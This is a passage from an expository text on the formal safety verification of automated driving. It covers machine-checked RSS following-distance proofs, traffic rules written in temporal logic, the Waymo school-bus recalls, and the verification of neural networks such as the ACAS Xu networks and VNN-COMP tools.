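Hasuo noted that the RSS proofs, written by hand, could contain mistakes, and suggested using theorem provers such as KeYmaera X, a successor to the prover the ACAS X team used. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to check the lengthways rules. In their model, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits while the gap is safe and must respond properly when it is not. They proved that no sequence of choices leads to a collision, whether the cars are driving in the same direction or towards each other. Oncoming cars need much more room, about 136 metres with the example's values if both cars must brake at 4 m/s².

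The proof for cars travelling in the same direction uses an invariant, as the cruise-control proofs do. The point where the rear car would stop if it braked at b_min is always behind the point where the front car would stop if it braked at b_max. In the example, the two stopping distances are 50 and 25 metres, so the invariant alone requires a gap of 25 metres. The other 18.2 metres of the safe distance allow for half a second of response time. The prover could in principle have completed the remaining algebra by itself, but this would have taken too long, so Strauss and Mitsch broke it into smaller steps.

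They also proved that the distances are minimal. If the gap is smaller than d by any amount, some behaviour within the limits leads to a collision. The distance therefore can't be safely shortened without changing an assumption, at least for cars that respond only by braking.

A rule can allow a range of accelerations, but software has to pick one. Strauss and Mitsch wrote a simple controller that always makes the same choice and proved that it refines the model, meaning it does only what the model allows. The steps of the B method on line 14 use the same idea. Strauss and Mitsch then proved that their translation of such controllers into Python preserves safety, although this proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

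A runtime monitor derived from the model checks software that nobody has proved correct. In one simulation, a faulty rear car kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started to brake, and hit the car in front. The monitor had raised the alarm early enough that the proper response would have prevented the crash.

The machine-checked proof covers only part of RSS. It assumes that a car stops before it reverses direction, which is true of driving forwards and backwards but not of drifting left and right, so Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways rules for later work. They also left out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to solve. The formula printed in their article is missing the factor ρ² in its second term. Without that factor the theorem would be false for response times longer than a second, so the model in the prover presumably has the correct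 version.

### Objections and replies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody in the rear car knows how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming a higher maximum braking rate for the front car, b_max, leaves fewer cases outside the proof but requires longer gaps. At the extreme, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. The researchers want regulators to choose the values. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) similarly defines b_max as the front car's maximum "reasonably foreseeable" deceleration.

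An agreed value for b_max, the hardest the front car is assumed to brake, settles who is to blame more easily than it prevents crashes. Suppose the value is 8 m/s² and a driver brakes at 10 to avoid a child. By the definitions in the 2017 paper, she has broken the front car's duty and is responsible if an RSS car runs into the back of hers. Few people would blame her, and matching how people assign fault was one of the aims of RSS. The best reply is to set b_max so high that hardly any vehicle exceeds it. In the example, raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 5 metres to the required following distance.

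Road friction is more troublesome because it can change while the car is braking. If rain halves the braking of both cars, the safe distance in the example rises from 43.2 to about 76 metres. Ice under the rear car alone raises the distance to about 101 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, extended the formula to slopes and varying road conditions. They found that allowing for the worst case can greatly restrict how the car may drive, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. Their finding is more credible because Weast worked at Intel, which promoted RSS. The Mobileye paper allows separate values for wet, icy and snowy roads, but these help only if the car can determine how slippery a stretch of road is before reaching it.

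To stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked car 5 metres ahead, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can drive at no more than about 17 kilometres per hour. If it prepared for this at every parked car, it would have to drive that slowly through most residential streets. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden road users keep within certain speeds and that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly run into its path. If a child does run out, the car must brake, but it may still hit the child. Under the rules, it would not be responsible. Mobileye's team can reply that the assumed speeds depend on the place, so regulators could set stricter ones near a school. Even so, parents probably care more about whether the car stops than about whether it was at fault.

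Hidden vehicles cause a similar problem. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the lead car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car may have no room to stop or swerve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody may be clearly responsible for the resulting crash, because the driver who swerved was not part of it. They prove that such crashes can't happen if all road users follow the rules, but the proof doesn't apply when some road users break them.

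The formula also assumes that its measurements are accurate. If the front car is travelling at 18 metres per second and the sensors report 20, the car behind will keep a distance of 43.2 metres when it needs 47.9. The Mobileye team addresses this by having at least two independent sensing systems detect each object. Hasuo points to research on rules that tolerate measurement errors. Extra distance can compensate for an error in measured speed, but not for a pedestrian the learned components fail to detect.

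Long gaps use up road space. At 20 metres per second, with cars 4.5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour if the gaps are 43.2 metres and about 2,500 if they are 23.9 metres. Other drivers also tend to move into a large gap, and the car then has to drop back again. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. That suits a guarantee, but the method searches for hard cases in which a car could still avoid a collision, so it replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones closer to the limits of physics.

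The distances are minimal, so they can shrink only if the assumptions or the permitted responses change. An automated car can usually brake harder than a typical human driver, and committing to 6 m/s² instead of 4 nearly halves the gap in the example, though harder braking may be unpleasant for passengers and the driver behind. Hasuo also describes a version that allows swerving as well as braking, which permits smaller gaps when the next lane is free. Engineers can therefore do more about overcaution than about the other objections.

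### IEEE 2846 and current uses

Strauss and Mitsch describe RSS as the basis of Mobileye's self-driving car. Intel has released a free software library that covers some of the rules, and announced it in slides for NIST, the US standards institute. For cars with human drivers, Mobileye has proposed a braking system that slows the car gently when a situation becomes dangerous, instead of waiting until a crash is imminent.

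The most visible result is IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by IEEE, the international engineers' association. Intel offered RSS as the starting point and Weast led the working group, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that about 30 companies took part, including Waymo, Zoox and Ford.

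The finished standard lists the assumptions about other road users that any safety model must take into account in a set of traffic scenarios, but it does not require RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road. Drivers don't expect her to jump into traffic at any moment, and the standard is meant to put such expectations in writing. It therefore addresses the problem that Seshia and colleagues raised about environment models that allow any behavior.

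According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard leaves out errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. Two companies can both comply and still assume different braking rates. IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), published in April 2025, gives developers ways to find reasonable values for these assumptions in a given scenario and to check them against the safety model's resulting behavior. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, followed in May 2026 and adds more scenarios and kinds of road user, according to a status report by IEEE (2026). The group also scheduled a workshop for July 2026 to collect proposals for new projects.

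*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS following distance to work out how far apart small aircraft should arrive at points along urban flight corridors, and warns that the rule does not guarantee good traffic flow. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that send some of their computing to remote machines. Network delay then adds to the response time. In the example with both cars at 20 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 4 metres to the safe distance.

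## Writing traffic law as rules a computer can check

A car can keep every RSS distance and still break the law, for instance by running a stop sign on an empty road. Traffic law also covers signals, priority, lane markings and overtaking. Legislators wrote it for human readers, so researchers have to restate each rule with exactly one meaning before a computer can check that a car obeys it. They usually do this in temporal logic, the notation that model checkers use.

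### Rules about time

A formula in temporal logic starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "a pedestrian is on the road". It joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time: G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give an example in which the arrow stands for "if … then":

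G(pedestrian on the road → (slow down U pedestrian on the pavement))

Whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the pavement. The operator U, used for "until", is stricter than the everyday word because it also requires that she eventually reach the pavement. If she sits down in the road and stays there, the car breaks the rule however long it waits. A weaker operator, W, allows the wait to go on for ever. Choosing between U and W is part of validating the rule.

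The basic version, linear temporal logic, expresses only the order of events, so a car that took an hour to stop would still satisfy "slow down until stopped". Metric temporal logic adds time limits. For example, "slow down U[0,5] stopped" means that the car slows down until it stops, within five seconds.

### A margin as well as a yes or no

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities, such as speed and distance, to temporal logic. Mehdipour's team found that researchers prefer it for traffic rules. An STL formula can be used to check whether a car broke a rule and to calculate how far it was from breaking the rule or how badly it broke it.

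Suppose a car must keep a required gap to the vehicle ahead throughout a trip of length T. The formula is G[0,T](gap − required gap ≥ 0), and its margin is the smallest value that the difference takes during the trip:

r = min over all times t of (gap(t) − required gap(t))

Under a German rule of thumb, the required gap in metres is half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. The table applies this rule to four moments of an invented trip.

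| Time (seconds) | Speed (km/h) | Required gap (metres) | Actual gap (metres) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| 20 | 110 | 55 | 52 | −3 |
| 30 | 80 | 40 | 47 | +7 |

The smallest difference is −3, so the car broke the rule and was at worst 3 metres short. If the gap at 20 seconds had been 57 metres, r would have been +2, and the car would have kept the rule with 2 metres to spare.

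Longer formulas combine the margins of their parts. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "eventually" takes the largest value over time. A planner can then search for the path with the largest margin, and a tester can search for the trip with the smallest.

The score doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, so a car that is 3 metres short of the required gap for one second scores the same as one that is 3 metres short for ten minutes. The choice of units can also change the score. If a car is 5 km/h below the speed limit and its gap is 4 metres longer than required, the smaller margin is the gap's 4. If the engineer measures speed in metres per second instead, the speed margin becomes 1.4 and is now the smaller one, though the car's driving hasn't changed. Engineers therefore have to decide how many metres of gap should count the same as one kilometre per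 hour, which traffic law doesn't specify.

### When rules conflict

Suppose a tree has fallen across the car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the oncoming one. The car can't follow all three of its rules, which are not to hit anything, not to cross a solid line, and not to stand still in a traffic lane.

| Option | Hits something | Crosses the line | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
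| Drive on | yes | no | no |
| Wait behind the tree | no | no | yes |
| Pass the tree when the other lane is clear | no | yes | no |

In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed one solution, a rulebook, which ranks the rules by priority. The car chooses the option that does best on the highest-ranked rule and uses the lower ones to break ties. If the rulebook ranks standing still as worse than crossing the line, the car passes the tree, but with the opposite ranking it waits until someone clears the tree away.

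Neither ranking works everywhere. A car that always crosses the line rather than stand still would also pull out to pass a queue at a red light. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a more precise remedy, which is to attach exceptions to a basic rule. The rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows crossing to get round a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". This keeps the car in the queue, provided it can tell a stalled vehicle from a waiting one, but someone still has to define caution.

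Someone also has to decide how the rules rank. Censi and colleagues place ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and customs, such as taking turns at a merge, below it. Their framework also lets two rules go unranked, so engineers don't have to settle every comparison. Xiao and colleagues instead require every rule to have a rank, so that an examiner can pass or fail a trip afterwards. A trip fails if the car could have taken another path that broke only lower-ranked rules. Helou and colleagues asked members of the public to judge 92 traffic scenes and compared one rulebook with models learned from their answers. Such judgments can show what people prefer, but they don't give the ranking legal force. Mehdipour and colleagues report no consensus on how far automated cars should follow prioritised rules of this kind.

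### What researchers have formalised

Published work covers parts of traffic codes. Many of the formalised rules come from Germany's version of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Esterle and colleagues wrote rules for dual carriageways, each in the form "whenever this condition holds, that one must hold too". Maierhofer and colleagues covered motorways, using court decisions as well as statutes, and later added rules for priority and traffic lights at urban junctions. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised overtaking and verified some rules, including safe distance, in Isabelle, the program that checked the seL4 proof.

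Most of the papers that Mehdipour's team reviewed specify only safety properties, such as never colliding or never leaving the lane. Manas and colleagues call it daunting to encode all the traffic law of even one jurisdiction and keep it current. Some teams hope that language models will help, and one system looks up the relevant law and has a model interpret it for the planner. Manas and colleagues warn that such a model may invent rules or misread exceptions. They consider it safer for lawyers to write the rules in a restricted form of English that a program always translates into logic the same way.

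Vague terms are difficult for a different reason, since they must first be given precise values. German law requires a "sufficient" distance, and Maierhofer's team worked with legal experts to turn this into a formula, drawing on court rulings and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. That rule always gives a gap of 1.8 seconds. At 72 km/h it requires 36 metres, less than the 43.2 metres in the RSS example, so a car could satisfy the German formula at a distance that is dangerous under RSS. Yu and colleagues analysed hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to decide how far a car must drift before it interferes with a neighbouring car. McLachlan and colleagues allowed a 5 per cent tolerance on speed limits to match how police enforce them.

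Each of these teams replaced a vague word with a number. A computer can check a rule written this way, but the number doesn't mean quite the same as the word. A gap of 1.8 seconds is sufficient on a dry road but reckless on ice, and a court would take the ice into account. Adding conditions to the rule can fix this case. Terms such as "reasonable" and "when safe" are harder to formalise, because they require a driver to weigh everything relevant, including things the legislators never thought of. A fixed list of measurements leaves those things out. Formalisation is still useful, since many rules contain no such terms.

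### The school-bus rule in full

One of the clearest rules in American traffic law is that drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers must wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back. States generally exempt drivers on the other side of a divided road, though they differ on what counts as divided.

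The rule needs six statements. The table marks those that depend on a camera.

| Statement | Meaning | Needs a camera? |
|---|---|---|
| bus | the vehicle is a school bus | yes |
| flashing | its red lights are flashing | yes |
| arm | its stop arm is out | yes |
| divided | a median or barrier separates the car from the bus | partly; a map may supply it |
| before | the car has not yet reached the bus | partly; other sensors can measure distance |
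| stopped | the car's speed is zero | no |

Two abbreviations keep the formula short. S means that the bus is signalling, and D means that the car has a duty to stop (∨ stands for "or"):

- S = flashing ∨ arm
- D = bus ∧ S ∧ before ∧ ¬divided

The rule has one part for stopping and one for staying stopped:

- Stop: G(D → (before U[0,τ] (stopped ∨ ¬S)))
- Stay: G((D ∧ stopped) → (stopped W ¬S))

Under the first part, a car with a duty to stop must do so within τ seconds and before it reaches the bus, unless the signals end sooner. Under the second, it must then stay where it is until the lights are off and the arm is in. The second part uses W instead of U because a bus may break down with its lights flashing, and under U a car that waited behind it would break the rule.

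This version still needs an exemption for cars that are too close to stop when the arm comes out. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop, so if the arm comes out when the car is 5 metres away, it breaks the rule whatever it does.

Someone must also choose when each statement counts as true. In December 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, sent Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a letter about school buses. The letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), lists passing a bus whose stop arm is only starting to extend among the behaviours under investigation. If "arm" becomes true only when the arm is fully out, a car can satisfy the formula and still do something the regulator is investigating.

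"Flashing" is hard to check because a flashing light is dark part of the time. Software that judged each image separately would conclude between flashes that the signal had ended, and if the arm was out of view, the formula would let the car proceed. The software therefore has to combine several images. Researchers have extended temporal logic to describe such requirements. In one example from Mehdipour and colleagues' survey, if the software labels an object a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still label it a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in the next five images. This checks whether the labels are consistent, not whether they are correct, so a detector that never recognised a cyclist would pass.

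### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already occurred, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

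The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing its fix that day and finished on 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

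On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the software fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a conflict between the rule that its cars wait for school buses and the rule that they avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved off to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

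Waymo's software therefore still had the rule about stopping, and the rule about priority vehicles had been there before August without causing this behaviour. A change to prediction brought the two into conflict, and the car wrongly followed the priority-vehicle rule. The fix stops the car from putting that rule first. An explicit ranking with the school-bus rule on top would have prevented this error whatever the software predicted, as long as the car had recognised the bus and its signals.

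A later incident in Austin began with a failure to establish whether a school bus was signalling. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, described it in a preliminary account in March 2026, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather, the bus stopped on an undivided road with its red lights on and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

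In the formula, that answer makes D false and lets the car proceed, even though every rule is in the right order. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the assistant gave that answer. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car. People evidently find this rule hard to follow too, though probably seldom because they fail to recognise a school bus.

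By mid-January the Austin district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had added five since its letter of 20 November, a slower pace than the 1.5 a week it reported then, even allowing for school holidays. The numbers are too small to measure what the fix achieved, but the violations had not stopped.

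On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA writes that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. NHTSA's description of the query doesn't give the total number of incidents. The earlier investigation also stayed open for almost a year after the fix, while the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before it. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if they had become much rarer per mile. Waymo's figure has a different weakness, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The query does not mean that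 the remedy failed, and NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. The case supports only the modest conclusion that a rule can be hard to follow reliably even if it fits in two lines of logic.

Waymo faced a similar problem in July 2026, when it recalled software that could let its cars drive at speed into motorway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have either wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November after further incidents in construction zones, and the company then halted freeway driving nationwide.

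Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The published account does not describe what the software did at that moment. The school-bus rule has the same weakness if a lorry passes between the car and the bus. The car must still wait, but its camera can no longer see the signal, so the software has to remember it.

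## Proving properties of neural networks

A driverless car can obey the school-bus rule only if its neural networks recognise the bus and its signals. Researchers can prove some properties of a trained network because it is a fixed mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another.

A proof about a neural network usually shows that for every input in a chosen region, the output stays in a chosen safe set. For a network that advises pilots, the region might be all situations in which another aircraft is more than 10 kilometres away, and the safe set might be any advice except a sharp turn. Such a proof covers the infinitely many inputs in the region, which is impossible by testing one input at a time.

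A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. In most of the work described here, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without the bend at zero, the network would be a single linear formula, which standard algorithms could verify easily.

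### Bounds and splitting by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A program has to prove the bound from the individual neurons.

The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Both x and −x run from −1 to 1, so both neurons output something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other. It isn't a counterexample either, so the answer is "unknown".

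The remedy is to split the region at x = 0, where both neurons bend, and compute the ranges again for each half.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In both halves y is at most 1, which is a tighter bound than the property requires, so the property is proved. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

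Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a method called CROWN, which encloses each neuron between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If a neuron's total z can run from a negative value l to a positive value u, then ReLU(z) never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example this gives

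- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two cancels the x and leaves y ≤ 1 without any split. Intervals lose the connection between the two neurons, but the lines keep it because both are written in terms of x.

Linear bounds are loose too. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 1. Looseness in one layer carries into the next, and with plain intervals it grows rapidly. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds with intervals to reduce communication between processors, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by 750 or more in a six-layer one. Both sets of bounds were still correct, but bounds that loose would rarely prove anything.

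Bounding alone is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved but may fail to prove a true one. Branch and bound, in principle, always reaches an answer given enough time.

### Why the number of cases explodes

One split settled both neurons in the example because they share an input. In general, each undecided neuron needs its own split, and n undecided neurons can produce 2^n combinations of "on" and "off", or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. A neuron whose total stays positive or stays negative throughout the region has no bend there, so it needs no split. A small region leaves few neurons undecided, which is one reason why proofs about small regions take much less computation.

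Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a question about a network. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such neuron for each condition and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1. The condition neurons can all output 0 at once exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

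A method that verified every network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The result concerns the worst case, though, and a network trained for a useful task may be far easier to verify than one that encodes a logic puzzle.

### Reluplex and the drone networks

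According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools before 2017 could handle only very small networks, such as a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their test case was ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. ACAS Xu chose its advice from a table of scores that took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers had explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

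Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets neurons take values that break the ReLU formula, then repairs them one by one. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the rest. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test properties in at most 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

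The team then checked ten properties that say something about flying. The table shows seven of them, two in one row.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | proved for 41 networks, 4 unfinished |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | proved for all 42 networks tested |
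| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | unfinished |
| If it is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for the 1 network tested |

The two false properties had different causes. The last was a real fault, which simulations had also shown, and the team expected the developers to retrain the network. But the 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a network that has already advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong, and the engineers found the error because they had written the specification precisely enough to check.

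Some of the proofs were slow, with the first row taking more than four days of computing. The results also depend on rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues do not claim complete soundness. The ten properties together do not prove that drones following the advice will avoid collisions, since that would also require a model of how the aircraft move, as in the work on ACAS X.

### The 2026 competition

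Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 sets of problems in the regular track and six in an extended track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set scores 100, and the maximum for the regular track is therefore 2,400.

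| Tool | Score | Problems solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN has won the competition every year since 2021. It starts with the straight-line bounds described above and adjusts their slopes to tighten them as much as possible. If that doesn't prove the property, it splits neurons and computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, uses a similar combination. The field has also grown. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular sets.

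α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the regular problems, which sounds as if the field is nearly finished. But contributors choose problems that are neither hopeless nor trivial for current tools, and no problem set may take more than about six hours in all. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries bounds without any splitting, still solved 1,551 problems. The score measures tools against each other and says little about how much of real-world perception anyone can verify. The problem sets themselves are more informative.

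| Problem set | Parameters | Input values | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | the advice suits the situation |
| Safety of learned controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the system stays within its safe states |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | small pixel changes don't alter the label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | small pixel changes don't alter the label |
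| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | pixel changes don't alter the label |

Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, mainly the weights. The largest network in the table, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the property it has to satisfy is much weaker. Some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons decided.

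Vision transformers are harder to verify for their size. They use the architecture behind current language models, which multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input and passes them through smooth curves. Unlike a ReLU, which splits into two exactly straight pieces, a curve is still curved after splitting. The contributors cut the number of layers to two or three to make verification feasible, and these networks label only about 60 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly. Another problem set uses YOLO, a family of programs that find objects in images. Its contributors replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas a car's camera typically records a million pixels or more.

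Verifiers, like other software, have faults. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an error in a tool called Marabou, which relied on an optimiser that could report no counterexample for a vision transformer when one was expected. The organisers now include problems with known answers, among them 100 logic puzzles translated into networks much as in the NP-completeness proof. In the longer term, they want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, just as Isabelle checked the proof for seL4.

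### Networks trained to be provable

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on example pictures. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs for a small region around each picture, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network then tends to learn weights for which even bounds that take little computation stay tight.

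Researchers measure standard accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy, which is the share that it labels correctly with a proof that no permitted change to the pixels alters the label. A permitted change of 8/255 means every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 8. Kaulen, who contributed a set of such networks to the 2026 competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each network and limited each attempt to 1,000 seconds. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars and cats, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds.

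| Pictures | Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

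Networks trained to be provably robust are much less accurate. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The normal network trained for changes of 8/255 labels 57.19 per cent correctly, and there is a proof that the label stays correct under such changes for only 35.49 per cent of the pictures. A change of that size is about 3 per cent of the colour scale, and people would usually still recognise the object. A car maker could not use a detector that misses four objects in ten, even with proofs.

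Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 ran out of time, after nearly 35 days of computing in total. For changes of 2/255, the wide network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy than the normal one. If all those unfinished attempts had ended in proofs, certified accuracy would have been 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 for the normal one, so the wide network may be more robust.

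### How far the size limit has moved

In less than ten years, verification has progressed from networks with 20 neurons to networks with millions of parameters. Some of the ACAS Xu properties took days to verify in 2017, and each now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The worst case has not improved, so the progress has come from tighter bounds, faster processors and networks trained to be easier to verify.

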